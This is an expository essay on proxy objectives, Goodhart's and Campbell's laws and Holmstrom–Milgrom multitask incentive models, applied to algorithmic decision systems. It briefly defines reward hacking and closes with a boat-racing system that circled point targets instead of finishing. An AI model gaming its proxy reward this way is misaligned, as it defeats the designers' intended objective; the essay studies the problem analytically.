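# Proxy objectives and multitask incentives in algorithmic decision systems

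## The problem of rewarding what can be measured

An algorithmic decision system is software that uses data about a case to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, which applicant to interview, or which post to put at the top of a news feed. Its designers usually give it a number to maximise. When what they care about is hard to observe, they use the number as a proxy, and the system may then raise the number while serving their actual goal poorly. Economists had already studied this problem in the pay of employees who have several tasks, and several authors have since applied the economists' models to machine learning.

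Suppose a social network estimates how likely a user is to click on each post and ranks the user's feed by that estimate. If 12 in 100 users click on a headline that withholds the point of the story, and 5 in 100 click on one that states it, the first headline ranks higher. It keeps that position even if most of the 12 close the page in annoyance, because the system doesn't record their annoyance.

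Clicks are the proxy in this example, the measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designer or society wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a feed, it might be to show people what they would be glad to have read. The two often agree because people tend to click on what interests them, which made clicks a reasonable proxy to start with. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes that ranking for engagement and ad clicks has "arguably" contributed to political polarisation, clickbait and mental health problems among teenagers. He is right to hedge, and he does not quantify any of these effects.

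### Principals, agents and rewards

Economists call the party that sets a reward the principal and the party whose behaviour responds to it the agent. A task is any activity by the agent that affects the principal's goal, and effort is what the agent puts into it, such as hours or attention. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises for each unit of the measure. A salesman on a 20 per cent commission faces a stronger incentive than one on 2 per cent.

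With a learning system, the designer is the principal and the system is the agent. The reward is a number that a program computes, not a payment. The nearest counterpart to incentive strength is how strongly training optimises that number. Effort has no exact counterpart either, but some resource is always scarce, such as places in a feed, model capacity or training time.

This literature often discusses two kinds of machine learning. In prediction, also called supervised learning, a function g(X) estimates an outcome Y from the known features X of a case. Training selects the function with the smallest average error on new cases, and a decision rule then acts on the estimate, for instance by granting credit whenever g(X) reaches a threshold c. In reinforcement learning, the system acts repeatedly, its actions affect the situations it meets later, and it learns by trial and error which actions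 bring the highest average reward, (1/T) Σ Yᵢ over T rounds. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. In Go, most moves bring no immediate reward and matter only because they affect the chance of winning later.

In both cases the algorithm evaluates decisions only by Y. Suppose that each decision also has a consequence Z, which the designer values just as much but nobody records, so that the decision is really worth Y + Z. The sum that the algorithm maximises omits Z, so two policies with the same Y count as equally good even if their Z is very different. If the actions that raise Y also raise Z, optimising the proxy improves both. Problems arise when the actions that raise Y differ from those that raise Z. Distortion is the gap between the mix of actions that a proxy rewards and the mix that the intended objective calls for. Gaming is narrower and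 refers to actions that raise the measure while adding nothing to the intended objective.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a learning system scores well on its proxy reward but badly on the intended objective. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains it through King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and daughter then did too. The story illustrates a wrong specification well, but it leaves out the more common case, in which the specification is correct but incomplete, and the rest of what matters cannot be written down as a number.

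### Where the idea comes from

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, published in 1975 and revised in 1995, is the best-known early catalogue of such cases. Kerr (1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its claims clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. Management measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained, but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so the measure missed most overpayments. The physician's statement often did not make clear which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have slowed down work that management also timed. New clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

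Kerr also describes Broward County, Florida, where courts appointed experts to judge whether elderly or disabled people were competent to manage their affairs. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of the 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr implies that the fees were to blame. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because he has no comparison with a county that paid a flat rate, and families may bring such cases mainly when the incapacity is obvious.

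Kerr offered four causes of misdirected rewards, and only two of them concern measurement: managers' fascination with simple "objective" criteria, and their overemphasis on behaviour that is easy to see. The third is hypocrisy, where the rewarder gets the behaviour it wants but claims to want something else. The fourth is a concern for morality or fairness over efficiency. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended some of the organisations that Kerr had criticised. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may do so sensibly by rewarding one and hoping for the other. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a university that pays for research and praises teaching has chosen a bad proxy or struck the balance it intended.

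Two maxims from the same decade usually appear beside Kerr's title. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote his as a half-joking footnote to a conference paper in 1975. The Bank had estimated a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, but it broke down within a couple of years. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) repeats the usual wording, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart's maxim is therefore about when a correlation stops being a guide to policy, and it does not involve an agent who neglects one task for another.

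Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, claimed that the more officials rely on a social indicator for their decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more its use will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions from the final test. In employment offices that rated staff by placements, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

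Kasy reports that employment agencies are considering algorithms that match unemployed workers to jobs to maximise the share of proposals that end in employment. He argues that if an agency also penalises people who turn down a proposal, the algorithm may systematically place workers in jobs below their qualifications, where they lose skills and wages. He infers this from the algorithm's objective and cites no agency where it has happened.

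These writings lacked a model of when rewarding a measure does harm and when it does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) provided one in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Their model could explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Three decades later, the argument appeared explicitly in work on machine learning. Kasy's (2020) lecture slides, *The social impact of algorithmic decision making*, list a paper in progress with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, *Multitasking, surrogate outcomes, and the alignment problem*. The alignment problem is that of giving a machine objectives that match one's own. Kasy and Abebe attributed it partly to the designer's inability to observe, and so reward, everything that matters. They proposed to analyse the resulting regret (the shortfall from the best available decisions),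 drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and the statistics of surrogate outcomes. Surrogate outcomes are those available earlier or less expensive to measure, such as blood pressure, that researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect on a later or more expensive one, such as death.

By 2024 Kasy was treating what had been "one source" of the problem as a fundamental limit. Where some relevant outcomes have no measure, he wrote, better engineering cannot remove the limits of automated decision-making, and the problem gets worse as the algorithm gets better at optimising. He argued that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed human behaviour instead of asking a designer to write one, can correct the weights on measured components but can never learn an unmeasured one. The earlier, weaker claim is hard to dispute, but the stronger one depends on how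 much the recorded data reflects unmeasured outcomes, and on whether it still does once the system optimises for that data.

### Who responds to a proxy

Three parties can change their behaviour when an organisation adopts a proxy. The first is the learning system. In the feed example, training adjusts the ranking towards posts that draw more clicks as data on clicks arrive. The second is the people the system scores, in this case publishers, who can see which headlines rise and write more like them. The third is the organisation that builds the system, which chose clicks as the target and decides how much computing power to spend on raising them and whether to keep the measure after complaints.

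An organisation is the principal of its algorithm, but from society's standpoint it is also an agent that responds to profit. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with whom?* therefore separates direct alignment, which asks whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers the effects on everyone else. In Kasy's example of a firm that maximises ad clicks and harms teenagers, the algorithm may still be serving the company's profit objective, in which case there is no failure between the algorithm and its operator. Kasy concludes that the choice of objectives needs democratic control. Even without accepting this conclusion, anyone who claims that a proxy has failed needs to say whose intended objective it has failed.

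The economic argument was developed for people, and it applies better to the people a system scores than to the system itself. People find effort burdensome and have purposes of their own. Kerr grants that some employees will care about doing their job well without a formal reward, and this goodwill protects the tasks nobody measures. An algorithm trained only on its reward has no comparable motive, but its designer can stop training, change the reward function and start again from the same point, which no employer can do with a workforce.

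### The argument in four steps

The case against rewarding what can be measured comes down to four claims, each of which evidence could bear out or contradict.

1. The agent has limited resources, so more of one task means less of another.
2. The available measures capture some valued tasks badly or not at all.
3. A reward for the measured tasks moves resources towards them.
4. What the intended objective loses on the neglected tasks can exceed what it gains on the measured ones.

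Rewarding one task does not always take effort away from others. If a clerk has idle hours, a bonus for one task may simply fill them. In chess and Go, the rules define winning completely, so a reward for winning leaves no unmeasured task to neglect. A reward may also be too small to change behavior. In Kerr's example, an insurance company gave raises of 5 per cent to outstanding employees, 4 per cent to nearly everyone else, and 3 per cent to those guilty of gross negligence, and many clerks did not care about a difference of one point. The same company cancelled the entire raise of anyone who was absent or late three times in six months, and with four or five points at stake, employees came to work.

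The last claim needs the most care, because it does not follow from the other three. Moving an hour from an unmeasured task to a measured one does harm only if the hour was worth more on the unmeasured task, and a reward that increases total effort can make up for some misallocation. There can also be benefits outside the tasks. *Screening with Multitasking* (2022), an economics working paper, models employers who observe only part of their employees' output and use it to decide whom to keep. Employees shift towards the observed part, as the argument predicts, and output suffers in the short term. But their differing responses can help the employer tell them apart, provided, among other conditions, that they all value their jobs about equally and that their preferences over output resemble the employer's.

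A proxy's reliability also depends on how far it is optimised. People often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the outcome of interest. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a correlation does not show whether further gains in the measure will keep improving the outcome as optimisation pressure increases. A proxy that works at one level of pressure can fail at a higher one. Imbue's *The value alignment problem in AI*, a podcast page about the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes a model of his in which optimising a proxy helps the user at first and harms the user later.

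A theoretical model assumes limited resources and poor measurement, then derives what an optimising agent would do. It can show that a loss is possible and under which conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. A field experiment that assigns incentive pay at random can show whether people shift their effort. To show a net loss, the researchers must also measure the tasks that the pay scheme left out, so they can only study omitted tasks that are measurable at some expense.

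Experiments on learning systems avoid this restriction because the researcher can specify both the proxy and the intended objective, train the system on the proxy and score it on the intended objective. They are less realistic, however, since the researcher partly chooses the gap between the two. Studies of deployed systems examine the gap where it occurs in practice, but they seldom have a comparison group, and the learning system, the people it scores and the organisation may all have changed their behaviour at once.

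Developers' reports on their own systems draw on training records and internal tests that outsiders rarely see, but developers have an interest in reporting success. Kerr, writing about consultants, observed that the managers who evaluate a new programme are often those who persuaded the firm to buy it, and that they collect success stories rather than evaluate it formally. A developer's report of a fault in its own system deserves more weight than a report of success because it goes against the developer's interest. It is good evidence that the fault occurred, but much weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because the developer chose where to look and what to publish.

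## The economic models of multitasking and distortion

Until the late 1980s, economists mostly modelled an agent with a single task. The principal saw the agent's output, which depended partly on luck, and hesitated to offer strong incentives only because luck made the agent's pay risky. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the field, concedes that this model cannot represent the problem in the title of Kerr's article, because it treats whatever the principal measures as everything the principal wants. Later models built on this one but dropped that assumption in two ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks that compete for effort, some of them easier to measure than others. George Baker, in 1992 and 2002, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in 1994, studied measures that respond to the agent's actions in the wrong proportions.

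### One task

Let a be the agent's effort, each unit of which is worth B to the principal. The principal cannot see a, only a measure x = a + e, where e is luck with mean zero and variance s². The principal pays the agent a salary k plus a bonus b for each unit of x, so pay is linear in x and b is the incentive strength. Effort costs the agent c(a) in money terms, and each further unit costs more than the last.

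The agent also dislikes risk, to a degree that economists summarise in a number r. If luck follows a normal distribution and an income m gives the agent a utility of −e^(−rm), then an uncertain income is worth exactly its average minus r/2 times its variance. A bonus multiplies the luck by b and its variance by b², so the agent values the contract at

k + ba − c(a) − ½rb²s².

The agent raises effort until its marginal cost, c′(a), equals the bonus rate b. The principal expects a profit of Ba − k − ba. The salary and bonus only move money between the parties, so they cancel when we add the two payoffs, leaving Ba − c(a) − ½rb²s². Both parties do best with the bonus rate that maximizes this sum, because they can use the salary to share it. That rate is b = B/(1 + rs²c″), where c″ is how fast marginal cost rises with effort. With B = 1 and c″ = 1, a risk-neutral agent should receive the full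 value of the work, b = 1. The best rate falls to a half at rs² = 1 and a quarter at rs² = 3.

### Several tasks and a joint cost of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom let a stand for a list of efforts, one for each task. Their leading example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which standardised tests capture, along with curiosity, reasoning and writing, which the tests mostly miss. The other symbols become lists or tables of numbers too:

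- B lists what one more unit of each effort is worth to the principal (B₁ for task 1, B₂ for task 2).
- b lists the pay rates on the measures of each task.
- Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the errors in those measures, with the variances s₁² and s₂² on its diagonal.
- C is the table of second derivatives of the agent's cost. C₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of task 1 rises with effort on task 1, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with effort on task 2.
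- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and r is risk aversion as before.

C₁₂ alone determines whether and how strongly the tasks compete. If it is positive, an extra hour of drill makes an hour of discussion harder to give, which is called effort substitution. If it is zero, doing one task doesn't affect how hard the other is. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, so doing one makes the other easier.

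As before, the agent works on each task until its marginal cost equals its pay rate. When the principal changes the rates slightly, the efforts change by C⁻¹ (the inverse of C) times the change in rates. An extra unit of effort is worth B to the principal and costs the agent b, so higher rates bring in C⁻¹(B − b) in value net of effort. They also add rΣb to the cost of the risk that the agent bears. At the best rates the two balance, C⁻¹(B − b) = rΣb, and multiplying by C and collecting terms gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution:

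b = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹B.

The solution applies when the agent puts some effort into every task under the best contract. It includes a term for how the tasks interact in the agent's costs, but no separate term for how they combine in the principal's product.

If the tasks do not interact and the errors are independent, the formula separates into a one-task formula for each. Otherwise, the right pay for one task depends on how well the principal measures the others. Suppose that two tasks are each worth 1 per unit, that C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, and that the principal measures task 1 perfectly. If the principal also measures task 2 perfectly, both pay rates should be 1. If the measure of task 2 is noisy, with rs₂² = 1, the best rate on task 2 falls to 0.5. The best rate on task 1 also falls, to 0.75, although nothing about task 1 or its measure has changed. As the noise in task 2 grows without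 limit, its rate goes to zero and the rate on task 1 goes to 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this spillover may be a large part of why incentive clauses are rare in real contracts, which the one-task theory had not explained.

### A task that nobody can measure

When the principal has no measure of task 2 at all, the solution becomes

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The agent is paid nothing for task 2, so it keeps that task's marginal cost at zero. One more unit of effort on task 1 raises that marginal cost by C₁₂, and the agent brings it back to zero by cutting effort on task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The numerator is therefore the value of a unit of task 1 minus the value of the task 2 work it displaces. In the denominator, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises once the agent has made that adjustment. This term matters only if the agent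 is risk-averse.

The formula assumes that the agent does some of task 2 without a bonus for it. One-task models usually assume that the agent does no work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this assumption is harmless with one task, because the level of effort without a bonus does not affect the best contract, but that it can matter a great deal with several tasks. If teachers taught only what earned them a bonus, a bonus for test scores would have no unrewarded teaching to displace.

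A simple example of the formula ignores risk (r = 0), values both tasks at 1 per unit, sets C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, and measures each effort from the level the teacher supplies on a flat salary. Changing the efforts by a₁ and a₂ from those levels costs ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ½a₁a₂. With no reward for task 2, the teacher sets a₂ = −½a₁. The teacher also equates the marginal cost of task 1 to its reward rate, so b₁ = a₁ + ½a₂ = ¾a₁. Hence a₁ = (4/3)b₁ and a₂ = −(2/3)b₁. Compared with the flat salary, the teacher's work is worth (2/3)b₁ more and costs (2/3)b₁² more, so the net gain is (2/3)(b₁ − b₁²).

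| Bonus rate b₁ | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0.17 | +0.17 |
| 1 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The best rate is 0.5, which gains the school 1/6 over a flat salary. A rate of 1, the full worth of task 1, would be right for a teacher with no other duties, but here it gains nothing, and a rate of 1.5 loses 0.5. If the school could measure both tasks, it would pay 1 for each, the teacher would put an extra two thirds of a unit into each, and the gain would be 2/3. With only task 1 measured, the school gets at most a quarter of that gain. If the teacher also dislikes risk and the tests are noisy, with rs₁² = 1, the best rate falls to about 0.29 and the gain to about 0.10.

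At every rate in the table, the extra drill is worth more than the lost discussion. The school ends up worse off at a rate of 1.5 because the teacher's effort has become too expensive, and the school pays for it through the salary it must offer to keep the teacher. The example supports the claim that a reward draws effort away from an unmeasured task, but it does not produce the stronger result, in which the neglected task loses more value than the measured task gains. With these costs, that result requires task 2 to be worth more than twice as much as task 1. If B₂ = 3, each unit of b₁ adds 4/3 in value on task 1 and removes 2 on task 2, and the formula gives a best rate of −0.5, which is a penalty for good test results.

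The loss can also set in gradually. Suppose each further cut in task 2 hurts more than the last, so that task 2 contributes a₂ − ½a₂² instead of a₂. Leaving effort costs aside, the total value of the teaching rises until b₁ = 1.5, then falls, and drops below its flat-salary level once b₁ passes 3. A school that tried rates only up to 1 would see steady improvement and have no warning of the later decline.

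### When the tasks are complements

These results depend on the sign of C₁₂. Suppose that pupils who read fluently are easier to draw into a discussion, so that C₁₂ = −0.5. A teacher who puts more into basic skills now also puts more into the rest, with a₂ = +½a₁, and the net gain from a bonus on test scores becomes 2b₁ − (2/3)b₁². The best rate is b₁ = 1.5, which produces a net gain of 1.5, whereas the same rate lost 0.5 when the tasks competed. This rate exceeds the value of task 1 itself because the bonus on basic skills is the school's only way to encourage the other kind of teaching.

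| How the tasks interact | C₁₂ | Best rate on task 1 | Gain with only task 1 measured | Gain with both measured | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3/4 |
| No interaction | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1/4 |

Showing that a proxy omits something valuable is therefore only part of the case against it. The omission reduces what incentives can achieve in every row of the table, but whether rewarding the measured task damages the omitted one depends on how the agent's costs for the two tasks are related, which cannot be inferred from a list of what is unmeasured.

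### When a flat wage is best

In the formula for an unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero when B₁ = B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ and negative when B₁ is lower. A negative bonus is rarely practical because an agent can often lower a measured score without effort, as a teacher could by letting pupils do badly. A penalty for high scores would then just lead to low ones. In such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the principal should pay no incentive on a desirable task, even with a perfectly reliable measure of it.

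Holmstrom and Milgrom's better-known result comes from a different assumption about costs. The agent's cost depends only on the total attention spent, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another. The agent also likes to work up to some limit, and within that limit does not care how the hours are divided and will follow the principal's wishes. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor. The owner can verify whether the work is finished on time, but no contract can measure the contractor's courtesy, care and helpfulness. They assume that the job is worthless to the owner without some of this unmeasured care.

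Suppose the contractor is willing to work eight hours a day for a flat fee, and the day's value is √(a₁a₂), where a₁ is hours spent on care and a₂ is hours spent on speed. With the flat fee, the owner asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 4. If the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, only hours spent on speed earn extra pay, so the contractor spends all eight on speed and the day's value is zero. A penalty on speed also fails, because the contractor then spends no time on speed. The flat fee is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

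The result is so sharp because the agent can substitute perfectly between the tasks. In the teacher's case, each further hour taken from discussion was harder to give up than the last, so a small bonus moved a little effort and a moderate one did some good. A flat wage is the extreme case of a more general tendency towards weak incentives. It requires that attention moves freely between the tasks, that the principal has no measure of an indispensable task, and that the agent does a fair amount of work without a bonus.

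If the first unit of effort has a marginal cost c₀ above zero, a bonus below c₀ produces no effort, and the smallest bonus that works already imposes a risk cost of ½rc₀²s² on the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat this as a fixed cost of rewarding any activity, which may outweigh the benefit when the activity is minor.

They use the model to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, which makes its quality easier to specify and check. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void such a clause.

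Holmstrom and Milgrom extend the argument to ownership. At the time, hamburger chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, whereas the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong rewards for current sales do little damage when given to a franchisee, who owns the long-run value of the business and will look after it, whereas a salaried manager with the same rewards would neglect it. The contrast fits the model well, but they already knew the facts they were explaining, and franchised and company-owned restaurants may differ in other ways.

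### A measure that responds in the wrong proportions

Distortion models do not require tasks to compete with each other. In Gibbons's simple version, the agent chooses a list of actions a, and the principal gets f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, where f lists what each action adds to the intended objective. The principal cannot contract on that value and can pay a bonus only on a measure g·a, where g lists what each action adds to the measure. The actions cost the agent |a|²/2, half the sum of their squares, so doing more of one action never makes another costlier.

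With a bonus rate b, the agent chooses a = bg. The actions follow the proportions of the measure, and the bonus rate only scales them up or down. The value less the cost is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², and this is largest at

b = f·g/|g|² = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g when we draw them as arrows. At that rate the surplus is ½|f|²cos²θ. A principal who could dictate the actions would choose a = f and obtain ½|f|². The best bonus therefore secures a share cos²θ of what is possible, provided that risk plays no part.

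The ratio |f|/|g| only corrects for units. If a school starts marking its tests out of 200 instead of 100, it should halve the bonus per mark, and nothing else changes. The angle matters because changing the bonus rate cannot alter it. If f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), so that both actions are valuable but the measure picks up only the first, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is a half. The agent does as much of the first action as the principal wants and none of the second. The second action goes undone because it earns nothing, not because the first draws effort away from it.

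Adding an action that only games the measure gives f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 2). This third action is worth nothing to the principal and raises the measure twice as fast as honest work does. The share falls to a tenth, and the best bonus rate falls from 1 to 0.2. Even then, the agent puts 0.2 into the useful action and 0.4 into gaming, so four fifths of the measured result comes from gaming. At a rate of 0.4, the cost of effort equals the benefit. At the old rate of 1, the principal gets a value of 1 for effort that costs 2.5, while the measure is 5.

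Gaming may also do direct harm, in which case f has a negative entry. Gibbons recounts that until 1992 Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the company's repair business across the state. If each unit of the third action above reduced the principal's value by 1, f·g would be −1, and any positive bonus would make the principal worse off.

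Gibbons notes that his cost function leaves out the potentially important case in which actions compete for the agent's attention. A cost table C can include it. The best single bonus then secures a share (fᵀC⁻¹g)² / ((fᵀC⁻¹f)(gᵀC⁻¹g)), where the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. This is again the squared cosine of an angle, but the angle now gives more weight to combinations of actions that have a low cost to the agent. For the teacher, the value is (1, 1) and the measure is (1, 0) throughout, and the shares of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to angles of 30, 45 and 60 degrees. When tasks compete for effort, the same test therefore behaves like a more distorted one. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to the scoring of AI benchmarks. It gives the best weights on several measures as (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where w is the social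 value of each measured item and M records how far feasible effort moves the items together. When each task has its own measure, this is Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution in different notation.

### Noise and distortion

A measure can be poor because it is noisy or because it rewards the wrong mix of actions, and the remedies differ. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, made these the two parameters that determine what a performance measure is worth. In the form that Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give for a single period, the best bonus for a risk-averse agent is f·g/(|g|² + rs²), where s² is the variance of the noise in the measure. The share of the possible surplus that it secures is then the product of two fractions:

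cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rs²).

Distortion affects only the first and noise only the second. For the teacher with independent tasks, a multiple-choice test of basic skills has g = (1, 0) and secures a half if it is perfectly precise. Hand-marked essays might reflect both kinds of teaching equally, g = (1, 1), but with considerable error. They secure two thirds at rs² = 1, a half at rs² = 2 and a third at rs² = 4. The distorted test is the better basis for pay only if the essay marks are very noisy or the teacher is very averse to risk.

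Asking several examiners to mark each essay and averaging their marks reduces s², and with enough examiners the share approaches one. Repeating the multiple-choice test cannot raise its share above a half. Kaarbøe and Olsen credit Baker with using this distinction to explain why firms sometimes give little weight to a measure with a high signal-to-noise ratio, since it may accurately measure something other than what the firm values.

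The two halves of the theory, risk and distortion, do not have equal empirical support. If risk limits incentives, firms in more uncertain environments should pay weaker bonuses, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports only weak support for this prediction. The distortion argument does not depend on risk aversion. If an agent is indifferent to risk, r = 0, so noise causes no loss and the angle alone determines the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom also state that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, and that an agent's costly manipulation of the measure can produce the same best rates as noise does. Some evidence suggests that employers weigh both properties. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) found that a measure's risk and distortion both helped predict its use in car-dealership managers' bonuses.

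### Why a well-correlated measure can be a bad target

Gibbons, following Baker, gives an example in which a measure's correlation with the outcome misleads the principal. A division's accounting earnings and its parent company's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may correlate strongly. But earnings reflect only the short-run effects of managers' actions, while the share price also reflects the long-run effects. A manager who receives a bonus based on earnings can therefore neglect the long run, a risk that the past correlation does not reveal.

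A measure can correlate strongly with value and still be useless for incentives. Suppose value is a₁ + u + v₁ and the measure is a₂ + u + v₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the agent's actions, u is a shared shock with variance 9, and v₁ and v₂ are independent errors with variance 1 each. While the actions stay constant, value and the measure have a correlation of 0.9. Yet a bonus on the measure raises only a₂, which adds nothing to value, so the extra effort is wasted. If instead value is a₁ + v₁ and the measure is a₁ + v₂, the correlation is zero while the actions stay constant, but a risk-neutral agent who receives a bonus of 1 per unit of the measure will do exactly what the principal wants.

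In past records, the correlation between the measure and the value reflects both the agent's actions and everything else that moved the two quantities. The effect of a bonus depends only on the actions, specifically on whether those that raise the measure with the least effort also raise the value. We can think of cos θ as a kind of correlation between the entries of f and g across actions, computed without subtracting their averages. Estimating it requires some knowledge of how each action affects both quantities, and records from before anyone tried to raise the measure may contain very little of that information.

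The same point holds in Baker's 1992 model, where the agent sees the circumstances of each case before acting and the principal does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that this is mathematically the same as having many tasks, one for each kind of circumstance. Suppose that half of the cars brought to a garage need a repair and half do not. A unit of repair work adds 2 to value on a car that needs it and nothing on a car that does not, but it adds 1 to the mechanic's measured sales on either. On average, a unit of work adds 1 to both value and sales, but the measure does not match value for either kind of car. Here f = (2, 0) and g = (1, 1), so cos²θ = 1/2. The best bonus leads the mechanic to do too little work on the cars that need it and some on the cars that do not.

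Baker's approach also explains why an informative measure can lose its value once pay depends on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen give his example of a school system that tests its pupils but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores reflect learning to some extent as long as nobody has a reason to teach to the test. Paying teachers bonuses for high scores would encourage work that raises scores without adding to learning, making the scores a worse measure of learning. This is close to Goodhart's maxim, but the model also predicts which actions will make the measure less informative.

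### What the models assume

**Linear pay.** James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that in the one-task model a step contract, which pays a high wage above some threshold of output and a low wage below it, can do better than any linear contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom responded in 1987 with a model in which the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching the results accumulate. Under its assumptions, the best contract pays in proportion to the final total. Gibbons considers these assumptions quite strong. For him, the lasting lesson is that the shape of a pay scheme can encourage gaming even when the measure is sound, because an agent on a step contract stops working once past the threshold. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, give a different argument for linear pay. If an agent can add risk to output at no cost, any stretch of the pay schedule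 that curves upwards rewards gambling. They show that a linear contract then maximises profit when the agent is indifferent to risk and has limited liability, meaning that pay cannot fall below a floor.

In the one-period models, an agent without a bonus has no reason to raise the measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen object that teachers may teach to the test anyway, because good scores suggest talent and can bring a higher salary or a better class later. In their two-period model, these career incentives add to the bonus or work against it. A better-aligned measure still raises the total surplus when the employer's only other information is the agent's true contribution. The result can reverse when the employer also sees a misleading indicator of quality that cannot be used in a contract. If the agent is already working to look good on that indicator, a measure distorted in the opposite direction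 may serve the employer better than an undistorted one. So setting the bonus to zero does not necessarily remove the incentive to game the measure.

Most of these models assume that the agent's preferences are fixed and that the principal cannot choose the agent. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, let a firm choose among managers who divide a fixed budget between a well-measured goal and a poorly measured one, using information that the firm lacks. They find that the firm should hire a manager who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm itself does. The firm can then attach strong incentives to the well-measured goal and rely on the manager's convictions to keep the other from being neglected. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that incentives should be weak when the tasks compete, so an agent's own values can substantially change which incentives are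 best.

The principal in these models cannot observe the agent's choices but knows what every action costs and contributes. That is a strong assumption when one of the tasks is not measured. To set a bonus on test scores, a school needs to know what the untested teaching is worth and how far drill displaces it. A school that believes the two are complements, with C₁₂ = −0.5, will set a rate of 1.5 and expect to gain 1.5. If they are in fact substitutes, it will lose 0.5. A school that makes the opposite mistake will set a rate of 0.5 and gain 5/6 when it could have gained 1.5. Either mistake leaves the school's gain 2/3 below the best possible, but only the first leaves it worse off than offering no bonus.

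## Models with a learning system as the agent

The designer of a learning system writes the objective that training optimises, whereas an employer can only pay for results and hope that the pay outweighs the employee's other concerns. If the designer could include everything that matters in the objective, the multitask problem would disappear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers cannot do this, for much the same reasons that employers cannot write complete contracts.

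A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are unattainable in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match their reasons to gaps in reward functions. People who draft contracts fail to think of every contingency, much as designers overlook side effects, and both drafting and engineering take time. Contracts cannot cover events that no court could verify, just as designers cannot include rewards that nobody knows how to make a system learn. Parties also leave terms open on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, as designers expect to revise a reward once they have seen the system run. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing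 game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

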